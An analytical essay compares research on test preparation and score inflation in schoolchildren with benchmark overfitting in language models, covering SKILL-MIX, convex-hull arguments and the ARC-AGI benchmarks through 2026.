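A model trained on a million egg problems is like a school class drilled on old exam papers. Education researchers have studied such classes since the 1980s. Their basic method is to give the pupils a second test of the same subject that they haven't been prepared for. If the preparation taught the subject, the pupils should do about equally well on both tests. If they do clearly worse on the second, some of the gain on the first was probably score inflation.

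### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues used this method in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), which studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Until 1986 the district's third-graders, who are eight or nine years old, took a commercial multiple-choice test. The district switched to a similar one in 1987. It published each school's results, which put schools under pressure to do well. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

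The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade, and the national average for these pupils at the time of testing was 3.7.

| Year | Test | Score of the median school in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
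| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

According to the official results, the district had returned to its 1986 level by 1990 after a bad year. On the old test, however, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The new test also compared pupils with a more recent national sample, which had set a higher standard. When the researchers adjusted for this, the 1990 score on the old test fell to 3.7, six months below the official result.

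Koretz and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because pupils hadn't bothered with a test that didn't count, or because teachers had taught them the actual questions on the official test. They gave 136 pupils a parallel form of the new mathematics test, with different questions written to the same plan. The median pupil scored at the 78th percentile on both forms. Neither explanation therefore seems to account for much of the gap, although practice from taking the official test first could have hidden a small effect.

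The questions on the parallel form were held-out items, in the sense used for language models, and the pupils did just as well on them. What they had learned worked on new questions of the same kind but much less well on another test of third-grade mathematics. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. A developer who checks a model only on held-out items from the same benchmark would miss it.

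The old test may have covered different topics, so Koretz and colleagues wrote another test that matched the new test and the district's curriculum in content but not in format. Some of its questions were open-ended, and some had more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder, the researchers first used pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Even after this adjustment, the district's pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the test with the unfamiliar format, though some other reading comparisons showed almost no gap.

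*Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes the claim that high-stakes tests inflate scores, objects that this evidence comes from an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The objection is fair because outsiders can't check the results. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because taking part was politically risky, and another district pulled out for that reason weeks before testing.

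### Gains in Texas

Texas provides evidence that anyone can check. During the 1990s, scores on the state's own test rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with no consequences for schools. They expressed each gain as an effect size:

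effect size = (later average − earlier average) / standard deviation of the scores

Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test. If the national test captured all the real improvement, more than half of the gain on the state test was inflation. That is a big assumption, because Klein and colleagues didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail. But some of the improvement in Texas was clearly real, because fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over a slightly earlier period, well above the gains in the country as a whole.

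Texas wrote new questions every year, so teachers couldn't drill pupils on the exact items. But it released the old questions, and the new ones were very similar in wording, graphics and content. Klein and colleagues thought practice on these question types was a plausible cause of the inflation, though they hadn't measured how much practice pupils got. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that Kentucky teachers credited the first gains on their state's test much more to preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

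Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the state mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between school averages on the two tests was 0.02. This is odd because averaging usually removes noise and strengthens a correlation. The correlation between that other mathematics test and a science test, for instance, rose from 0.55 for pupils to 0.78 for schools.

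Unequal preparation could explain this. Pupils at the same school get much the same preparation, so their scores still show who is better at mathematics. But if some schools drill much harder than others, a school's average score partly reflects how hard it drilled its pupils. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the same problem in comparisons of models from different developers. Klein and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they warn against drawing conclusions from 20 schools that weren't representative of the state.

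### Where educators draw the line

Educators have tried to say which kinds of test preparation are acceptable. *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests* (Mehrens, 1989) presents a seven-practice scale that Mehrens developed with John Kaminski. The last column of the table below adds a rough equivalent for language models.

| Point | What the teacher does | Rough equivalent for a model |
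|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaches the district's objectives without looking at what the tests cover | Training on ordinary textbooks |
| 2 | Teaches general test-taking skills | Practice with many question formats |
| 3 | Teaches objectives that may come from looking at a variety of tests | Problems on topics that many benchmarks share |
| 4 | Teaches the objectives of the test the pupils will take | Problems on the topics of one benchmark |
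| 5 | Does the same in the test's own format | Word problems in the style of GSM8K |
| 6 | Gives practice on a published parallel form | Training on the benchmark's public training set |
| 7 | Gives practice on the test itself | Training on the test items |

Mehrens and Kaminski consider point 1 always ethical, point 2 usually ethical, and points 6 and 7 never ethical. They put the line somewhere between points 3 and 5, depending on what people want to conclude from the scores. For most purposes, Mehrens would draw it between 3 and 4. Parents who want to know how their child will do at another school next year, for example, care about the whole subject, not only the objectives on one test.

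By this standard, much ordinary model training is improper. Machine-learning researchers consider it proper to train on a public training set, although this is quite similar to practising on a parallel form of a test. They and the people who apply this standard can both be right if they draw different conclusions from the scores.

In *Teaching to the Test?* (ASCD, 2001), the education researcher James Popham distinguishes "curriculum-teaching", which teaches the knowledge or skills that a test represents, from "item-teaching", which teaches the test's questions or close copies. If a test question is about Gloria, who has 14 pears and eats 3, he counts a classroom problem about Joe, who has 14 bananas and eats 3, as item-teaching. He also describes a vocabulary test with 25 words that represent a list of 500. A pupil who gets 60% should know about 300 of the 500, but if the teacher has drilled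 the 25 words, the score is almost no evidence of how many of the others the pupil knows.

The vocabulary example is convincing, but the fruit example, like the egg problems, leaves unclear how much has to change before the class is just practising subtraction. An earlier paper by Popham, *Appropriateness of Teachers’ Test-Preparation Practices* (1991), has a more useful standard for such cases, which is that preparation shouldn't raise scores without also raising mastery of the subject. Whether practice is appropriate then depends on what it achieves, however closely it resembles the test.

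Popham thinks this standard rules out practice that uses only the test's format. If a test's addition problems are in vertical columns, pupils who practise only with columns may struggle when the same sums appear in a row or a story. He recommends practising all three. When he surveyed 172 teachers, administrators and school board members, a majority in every group thought practising only the test's format was appropriate. He didn't measure how this practice affected pupils, but the district's results on the test with an unfamiliar format suggest his concern was justified.

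The same standard applies to the variants that developers generate for models. A hundred new versions of each MATH training problem could teach a wide range of mathematics or just repeat the same few thousand patterns. Developers can't tell which by counting the problems or checking for exact copies. Popham adds that teachers can hardly avoid item-teaching when a test lacks a clear description of what it covers. Developers have a similar difficulty with a benchmark that is supposed to measure something as vague as "reasoning".

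Teachers can narrow their teaching to what a test usually covers, even without copying its items. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) examines results on individual questions from three states' tests under No Child Left Behind, a federal law that required annual testing. The tests predictably emphasized some parts of the official curriculum and left out others. Students did better on questions about material that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers concentrated on it.

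### Coaching for the SAT

Much of the research on individuals concerns the SAT, an American university admissions test whose mathematics and verbal sections were each scored from 200 to 800. Coaching companies have advertised gains of over 100 points, but their customers choose to take the course and tend to be wealthier and more motivated than other students, so they might have improved more than those students even without coaching.

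Derek Briggs, a specialist in educational measurement at the University of Colorado, tried to separate these effects in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*. He used a national survey that followed students through high school, and concentrated on 4,730 who had taken the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test, and later the SAT or a rival test. He then fitted this equation to the scores for each section:

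score = b₀ + b₁ × coaching + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + … + error

Coaching is 1 for students who took a commercial course and 0 for the others. The x terms are other facts about each student, such as PSAT score, family background, school grades, motivation and other preparation. The number b₁ is the estimated effect of coaching among students who are alike in all these respects.

When Briggs adjusted only for students' earlier PSAT scores, coaching seemed to add 19 points in mathematics and 14 in verbal. Adjusting for all the other factors as well reduced the estimates to 15 and 6. Students in general gained about 60 points between the two tests, so a company that advertises its customers' whole improvement is taking credit for a lot of improvement that would have happened anyway.

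The exact size of the effect is uncertain, partly because a survey can't measure every difference between students. In his dissertation, Briggs estimated gains of about 10 to 28 points for mathematics and 3 to 20 for verbal. Education Week (2011) reports that his later review of three national data sets found a total effect of around 30 points. These gains are small, since the standard deviation of each section is about 100 points.

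Longer or better courses might do more. *Redux*, from FairTest, an organization critical of standardized testing, describes a study in which Jack Kaplan taught 34 students SAT mathematics through 20 hours of classes and 7 to 12 hours of individual tutoring. His students gained an average of 78 points, against 15 in a comparison group, so he put the effect of coaching at 63 points. Briggs (2002) replied in *Comment* that the results were suggestive but the evidence was still thin. Kaplan's study was small, and he was evaluating his own teaching.

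Practice can also raise a score by reducing slips on material the test-taker already understands. One anecdote comes from a commenter on *Learned helplessness about “teaching to the test”*, who had already studied mathematics three years beyond anything on the SAT. Practice raised their accuracy on SAT-style problems from about 90% to 97%. The commenter called this a genuine improvement, but not one in mathematics that mattered to them.

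The SAT results show that a short course adds little to years of schooling. Developers train models in a way that is closer to practising one task for hundreds of hours, which the SAT results don't cover.

### A memory for 79 digits

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, 1980) describes a student who did practise for that long. The student, known as S.F., had ordinary memory and intelligence for an undergraduate. In each trial he heard random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed.

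S.F. began with a normal span of about 7 digits. After more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages for groups that didn't work as times, and organized the groups into larger ones.

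When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits after about three months of practice, his span fell back to about six consonants. In another test, they chose digits that he couldn't easily turn into running times, and he did little better than when he started. He had learned a very effective method for remembering one kind of material, but his short-term memory had apparently not grown.

S.F. is often used to show how narrow the effects of practice can be, and his case does support that point. But he wasn't retrieving answers, because the digits were random and he had almost certainly never heard any of the long sequences before. His case shows that a skill can be real and impressive but still almost useless for a task that looks very similar. Someone who argues that a model's skill is mere recall because it fails on slightly different problems would have to say the same of S.F.

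### Practice and general ability

Practice can also raise scores on intelligence tests, and psychologists have asked whether it makes people more intelligent. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor that accounts for this pattern *g*, or general intelligence, and a test's "*g* loading" is how strongly its scores depend on *g*.

If practice raised general intelligence, the gains should be largest on the tests that depend on it most, which are those with the highest g loadings. *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests*, a 2007 paper by Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier, combined 64 studies, with 26,990 participants in total, in which people took the same set of intelligence tests more than once. After statistical corrections, the correlation between a test's g loading and the gain on it was −1.00, meaning that the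 gains were largest on the tests that depended least on general intelligence.

This is good evidence that people who retake intelligence tests mostly get better at those particular tests. The correlation describes only which tests had the larger gains, so it doesn't mean that practice makes anyone less intelligent. The perfect correlation also depends on the corrections, so it shouldn't be taken too literally. Most of the gains came from taking a test again, which is very different from studying a subject for years.

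Other researchers have tested for far transfer, in which training in one thing improves performance on very different things. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Giovanni Sala and colleagues pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, video games, music, chess and other activities. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. But once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on distant abilities such as reasoning was zero.

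These programmes trained people in a fairly narrow activity, usually for a limited time. The review gives little reason to expect chess lessons to improve children's mathematics, but it doesn't show that a broad education has no general benefits.

### How well the comparison with students holds

Preparation can teach a student or a model three things. It can teach the subject, as seems to have happened to some extent with fourth-grade mathematics in Texas. It can teach the format, which helps explain why older language models caught up on multiple-choice benchmarks after practice. Or it can teach only the items sampled for the test, such as Popham's 25 vocabulary words. A commercial SAT course typically combines content review, practice questions and an introduction to the format, so even for people it's hard to say which part produced a gain.

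Models can practice far more than students, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a student about 33 years at 50 a day. With that much practice, a model can succeed with methods that would be hopeless for a student, such as learning a separate pattern for every common type of problem. But a large enough set of problems may also cover the whole subject, which no SAT course could do.

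Students also bring knowledge and skills to the exam that the preparation course didn't teach them. PSAT and SAT scores have a correlation of almost 0.9, so most of the differences between students exist before any last-minute coaching. A language model's developers supply nearly everything it learns, and it is often unclear which training counts as general education and which as exam preparation. The small Llama model that improved so much after Wang and Heckel's preparation looks more like a student who had misunderstood the instructions than one who had crammed.

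Giving all test-takers the same preparation seems to have opposite effects on people and models. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues examined a South African training study and found that scores on a reasoning test reflected general intelligence less after training than before. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed more closely about which models were best after every model had practised. A likely reason is that people in a study usually start with similar experience of such tests, while models start with very different amounts, so practice adds something irrelevant to people's scores but removes an irrelevant difference between models.

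The most important difference is that exams were designed for people and checked on people. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, argue that a good bar exam result is a reasonable sign that a person will be a competent lawyer, but that an AI system's result measures only its performance on the exam. The exam doesn't test whether a candidate can calm a nervous client, for example, but nearly every adult can do this to some extent. In people, the ability to answer legal questions comes with many other abilities that examiners never had to check, and these abilities may not go together in a model.

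Riemer and Peter go too far when they write that learning for a test builds understanding in humans, while optimizing an AI system just makes it better at that test. The third-graders in the anonymous district are a clear counterexample to the claim about humans, and Riemer and Peter give no measurements to support the claim about AI. If nobody has checked an exam on models, that is a reason to check it, but not evidence that models lack everything the exam usually indicates in people.

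No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* raises a more useful question: who will do better on an advanced mathematics course, a pupil who scored well after intensive preparation and a dozen similar past papers, or one who scored lower with no preparation? We can't tell from the scores alone. Someone would have to find out how both kinds of pupil do on the course, and the same is true of models.

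### What each side can still claim

Students who prepare for an exam often learn a good deal that works only on the test, and doing well on new questions of the same kind doesn't rule this out. So people who defend training on similar problems can't cite students as proof that a model trained this way must have learned the subject. They can still argue that preparation is a normal way to become competent, and that it is unreasonable to dismiss a skill just because someone practised for it.

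The research supports critics who expect practised skills to be narrow, but it doesn't support the claim that every narrow skill is recall. S.F. had a real skill at remembering digits, even though he failed with letters. The studies also fit Sutskever's suspicion that skill from very long practice may not carry over to other things.

The evidence from human test-takers best supports Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. People can improve greatly at a task, even one from an intelligence test, without any sign that their general ability has improved. This doesn't show that the same is true of models, whose training covers far more subjects than any programme Sala and colleagues reviewed.

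The results from the 20 Texas schools are what we would expect if unequal preparation had distorted comparisons between schools, so they give some support to preparing all models equally. But equal preparation only makes the comparison fairer. If every school had drilled its pupils equally hard for the state test, parents could have trusted the ranking more, but every school's score could still have exaggerated how much mathematics its pupils knew.

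## What counts as a new problem

The third-graders in the anonymous district could answer new questions that followed the plan of their official test, but did much worse on another test of the same mathematics. Whether they could solve new problems depends on what "new" means. Arguments about language models often stall over the same question, when one person cites held-out items that a model solved and another replies that those items weren't new enough.

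### Five criteria and their mistakes

People use at least five criteria for a new problem, and each of them gets some cases wrong in both directions.

| A problem is new if… | Familiar, but the criterion calls it new | Unfamiliar, but the criterion calls it old |
|---|---|---|
| the training data don't contain its wording | The egg problem retold with cartons, which a model can answer by recalling "31" | The egg problem with "2 boxes break" in place of "5 eggs break", which needs a different calculation |
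| someone wrote it after training ended | An egg problem written this morning | A puzzle in an old notebook that nobody ever put online |
| the training data contain no method for solving it | A game invented today in which pressing any key wins | A contest problem that a textbook method solves, once someone notices that the method applies |
| it combines known skills in a way the training data don't | "Work out how many eggs are whole, then spell the answer backwards" | A very hard proof about prime numbers by induction, because easy proofs combine the same two things |
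| the developers didn't foresee it | A riddle from a forgotten forum that is in the training data without the developers' knowledge | A kind of problem that the developers thought of but never trained the model on |

Wording is the easiest of these to check if the training data are public, but it is the least informative. In the example with the boxes, 14 of the 16 words are the same as in the original problem, but the solution is different. In Kambhampati's renamed planning puzzles, the names change and the solution stays the same. These puzzles are a good test of whether a model depends on familiar words, but a model that passes hasn't necessarily solved a new kind of puzzle.

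A model is very unlikely to be copying an item with a recent date, and testers can use the date without seeing the training data. But a new item can still closely resemble old ones, as each year's new questions in Texas did. A date also stops being useful once developers train the next model on more recent text.

A problem with no known method of solution is probably closest to what people mean by a new problem. This kind of newness is also the hardest to establish, because a method can appear in the training data under another name, in another subject or in pieces. The unit distance problem is a fairly clear case because mathematicians had tried to solve it and failed, but few test items have that kind of history.

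Chollet's own criterion is stricter than the last one in the table, because the problem must also be new to the system. That would exclude the forum riddle.

The right criterion depends on the claim. A problem's recent date is nearly enough to show that a model isn't copying an answer. Showing that the model isn't applying a stored pattern takes a problem that requires an unfamiliar method, and showing intelligence in Chollet's sense also requires ruling out preparation by the developers.

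### Counting combinations

New combinations are an especially useful criterion because a calculation can show that some combinations must be absent from the training data, without a search for each one. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) collected 101 language skills described on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They chose k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to illustrate all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences about the topic. When the researchers tried the task with four skills, they took over seven minutes per answer on average.

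The number of possible tasks, with N skills and T topics, is

N! / (k! × (N − k)!) × T

Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills for their strictest version. The remaining 84 skills and 100 topics give about 3 billion tasks with five skills and 41 billion with six. These counts alone don't prove that the tasks are new, since a training corpus may have 50 billion sentences. But very few of those sentences will show several rare skills at once.

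Let pₛ be the average share of sentences that show a given skill, pₜ the average share that mention a given topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the average combination appears this many times in the training text:

pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

When this number is below 1, it is also an upper limit on the share of all combinations that appear at least once. GPT-4's training data are secret, so Yu and colleagues based their estimates on a large public collection of text. They put pₛ at no more than 0.0144, pₜ at no more than 0.0022 and L at no more than 50 billion. By these estimates, at most 7% of five-skill combinations and 0.1% of six-skill combinations could have appeared in training.

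On the strictest version, GPT-4 earned full marks on about 12% of the tasks with five skills and 8% of those with six. Even if it had succeeded on every combination that appeared in training, new combinations would still account for 5 of the 12 percentage points and nearly all of the 8.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Skills probably cluster in real writing. A paragraph of a political speech may well contain a metaphor, a red herring and a self-serving bias. If combinations of five skills were twice as common as estimated, GPT-4 could have seen every one that it got right. The argument is much stronger for six skills, where the estimate would have to be about 80 times too low. Another weakness is that GPT-4 marked the answers, including its own, though the researchers spot-checked the marks.

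The argument shows that GPT-4 wasn't copying whole passages, which some people still thought possible in 2023. It doesn't refute Kambhampati's account, which already allows for new sentences. It also doesn't rule out training a model for the test. In preliminary trials, fine-tuning on sample answers raised scores somewhat, so Yu and colleagues published only a tenth of the skills and topics.

They also thought the test could expose "cramming for the leaderboard". Falcon-180B-Chat and Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above Llama 2 70B Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse at combining skills. Cramming would explain this, but there could be other reasons why a model that does well on exam questions struggles with this unusual kind of writing.

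### Outside the training data

Critics often say that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between training examples. In 2021 the machine-learning researchers Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that this is almost never true in the geometric sense of "interpolate".

Suppose each example is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points, it is the line segment between them. For many points on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new point is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside.

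A new point can be inside the hull only if at least one training point lies as far out as it does in the same direction. On a flat surface, this soon happens. With hundreds of coordinates there are so many directions that even an enormous training set has hardly any points far out in a particular one. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will almost certainly be outside the hull unless the number of training points reaches roughly

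2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. For 1,000 dimensions, about the number of pixels in a tiny black-and-white photograph, the number of points has nearly 150 digits. Practically every test item is therefore outside the hull, and answering one correctly counts as extrapolation.

Success on images outside the hull isn't enough to show competence rather than recall. If you add a little random speckle to a training photograph of a cat, the result is probably outside the hull too, and Chollet's lookup table would still label it correctly by copying the label of the nearest stored photograph. The hull puts this slightly altered example in the same class as a completely unfamiliar one. Balestriero and his co-authors concluded only that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalize.

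A critic might say that models succeed only near their training examples, but whether this is true depends on how we measure distance. The problems about eggs and coaches are far apart if we compare their words and very close if we compare their methods, so choosing a measure raises the original dispute about what counts as a new problem.

### Puzzles meant to resist practice

The ARC puzzles are the best-known attempt to build problems that nobody can practise for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

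One puzzle shows pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair is black with a few single coloured squares. In the second, every blue square has an orange square added above, below and on each side, and every red square has a yellow square added at each corner. Squares of other colours don't change. Most people see the rule quickly, and there is little they could have studied beforehand to help them.

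The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles: 400 easy ones for public training, 400 harder ones that researchers can use to test their own systems, and two hidden sets of 100 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). The public training set is meant to show the format and teach a system the basic ideas the puzzles assume, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet and colleagues write that because every puzzle follows a different rule, it "should not be possible to prepare" for any of them.

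The competition results suggest that competitors could prepare a lot for the puzzles. In 2020, the successful entries combined operations that programmers had chosen beforehand, trying huge numbers of combinations. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and all the entries together could have solved 49%. By 2024, competitors could train on 400,000 extra ARC-like puzzles, or on the output of a program that generates endless new examples of the 400 public ones.

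In 2024, though, a model needed to adapt to the individual puzzle as well as having seen many others. The best systems that had a language model produce the answer directly also fine-tuned the model on each puzzle's example pairs just before solving that puzzle. According to Chollet and colleagues, no such system scored above 11% without this step.

### What o3 had practised

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a preview of its reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used far more computing to make 1,024 attempts at each puzzle before answering.

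ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI had said that this version was trained on 75% of the public training set (300 puzzles). OpenAI had given no further details. ARC Prize said it hadn't tested a version without this training, so it didn't know how much of the score came from ARC data.

Some observers felt that OpenAI had trained its model for the test. Chollet defended the practice, saying that adapting a model to the puzzles "is what the public training set is for", and that as far as he could tell OpenAI hadn't generated extra puzzles. OpenAI staff said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the model's training and that the model wasn't fine-tuned further for them.

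The defence is a good answer to the charge of cheating, because Chollet's team had published the set for this use and the puzzles that counted were hidden. It is weaker as an explanation of what the score means. The chart compared o3 with earlier models that, as far as anyone had said, hadn't been adapted to the puzzles. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object to this kind of unequal comparison. Training on 300 puzzles with 300 different rules could still teach a model which sorts of rule to expect, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or continuing a line until it hits something.

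When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 53% at its medium setting, well below the preview. The released o3 was a different model and used less computing per puzzle, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of training on those 300 puzzles, even if the released model had never trained on an ARC puzzle. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without the puzzles and test both with equal computing. The result does show that a publicly available model could solve about half of the hidden puzzles.

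*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) gives some reason to think special training isn't essential. Moghe and Chin used DeepSeek V3.2, an openly available model, with its long reasoning switched off and no fine-tuning on ARC. It solved 15.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles when asked for an answer directly. They then wrote software that had several copies of the model describe the pattern in a puzzle and another copy turn the descriptions into a program. If the program failed on the example pairs, the model could start new copies to look for a different pattern. This raised the score to 67.25%.

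The model's training was the same throughout, so extra training can't explain the rise. But these puzzles had been public for years and may have been in DeepSeek's general training data. Moghe and Chin acknowledge this and warn that their result may overstate how well the method would do on hidden puzzles.

### From 3% to over 90%

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules. An average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. At least two people from the general public solved each puzzle. Models scored very low at first but improved quickly.

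| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Best entry in the public competition | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software that checks and improves its answers | 54% |
| 2026 | Best systems | Above 90% |

The conditions weren't equal. The competition used a separate hidden set and allowed only about $0.20 of computing per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro with the added software cost about $31. Still, a rise from 3% to over 90% is far too large for these differences to explain.

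Chollet and his team suspected that familiarity was part of the explanation. ARC's files store each colour as a number, and the team's prompt to Gemini 3 Deep Think contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers. In their report on the 2025 competition, the team conclude that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training.

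That is convincing evidence that the model knew the format, but much weaker evidence that familiarity produced the score. People have discussed ARC online since 2019, so a model could learn the colour code without practising any puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also hardly helps anyone find a puzzle's hidden rule.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The team designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, with this problem in mind. It replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of overfitting that could make a score misleading.

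Task-specific overfitting happens when someone trains or designs a system with knowledge of the public games and then tests it on those same games. To show how little such a score means, the team released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves.

Domain-specific overfitting is a disapproving term for training on similar problems. It means preparing a model for the type of game in ARC-AGI-3 in general. A developer might train the model on many artificial lookalikes, or give it advice that helps only with ARC-AGI-3.

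The team hired researchers to write harnesses, the supporting software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers between moves and which tools it can use. The researchers had access to only three of the public games while writing them. The team then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1%, but in another it stayed at 0%. The harnesses had evidently helped with some games and not others, even within the same benchmark.

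ARC-AGI-3's rules reflect these concerns. It has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are deliberately harder and different in kind, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. The public set is now a demonstration rather than training material, and the official leaderboard ignores scores on it. So in 2026 Chollet's team tries to discount the kind of practice he defended in 2024. The two positions are consistent, because the earlier competition invited people to build systems for the puzzles, while the new leaderboard is meant to show how general-purpose models perform without special preparation.

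The rules can keep advice out of the harness, but a company can still train its model on games similar to the test games. The paper says targeted preparation will be discounted only "to the extent possible", and little discounting may be possible when the model is secret.

### Astra's two scores

The best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored 0.50%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Neither number is the share of games it won. The score for each completed level compares the number of actions a typical successful person needed with the number the model needed:

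level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than the person gets a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and the setup is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. With extended reasoning off, Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter, compared with 35.2% without it.

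OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With settings that retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

The 37-point gap between the two harnesses shows how much a model loses when it can't keep its earlier thoughts. It isn't evidence about novelty, because the games were equally new to Astra under both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol got that score with the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's lower score, 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

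Critics have objected to the higher score on other grounds. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's results depend on heavy prompt optimization, and calls the adapter proprietary and unavailable to rivals. But TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Astra also scored 62.7% with a minimal, neutral harness on which every model had scored close to zero six months earlier, and prompt optimization can hardly explain that result.

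The adapter doesn't seem to be domain-specific overfitting either. It contains no advice about the games, and its features are useful for any long task. A company could still have picked those features because they raised this score, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even choosing a model's tools by hand can inflate results. The more serious possibility is that Astra trained on lookalike games. That would have raised both scores, so comparing them can't reveal it.

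### Whether the criterion keeps moving

Many people find this history exasperating. Critics said models couldn't solve new problems and offered ARC as proof. When o3 did well, Chollet said passing showed little about a system's intelligence. When models mastered ARC-AGI-2, his team suspected overfitting. Now that Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3, the team points out that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format. If people call every problem familiar as soon as a model solves it, then "models can't solve new problems" is true by definition, whatever models can do.

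Problems become familiar to models as developers add to the training data. A planning puzzle with scrambled names may have been new to GPT-4 but thoroughly practised by a model released two years later. Someone who calls the puzzle new for GPT-4 and familiar for the later model has applied the same criterion to different training data. The objection that they changed the criterion is fair only when their sole evidence that a problem was familiar is that the model solved it.

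A harder test can apply the same criterion as the one before it. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. His team makes new tests to find out whether that has happened. This standard has been fairly stable, although *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

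The better defence is to say beforehand what a result will mean. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI", so it wasn't inventing an excuse when it repeated this in September. It also expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, and ARC Prize reported that it had been wrong. It wasn't adjusting its criteria to suit itself, because they allowed results to count against its own predictions.

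The team was less careful about the earlier puzzles. In its report on the 2025 competition, it repeats the claim that nobody should be able to prepare for the tasks, then says a few pages later that models have overfitted to them. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the first describes what the designers intended and the second describes what they think happened. But the complaint is largely justified here, because the team had not said before the scores rose what evidence of familiarity would make it discount a good result, and the colour codes are weak evidence for a claim as important as overfitting.

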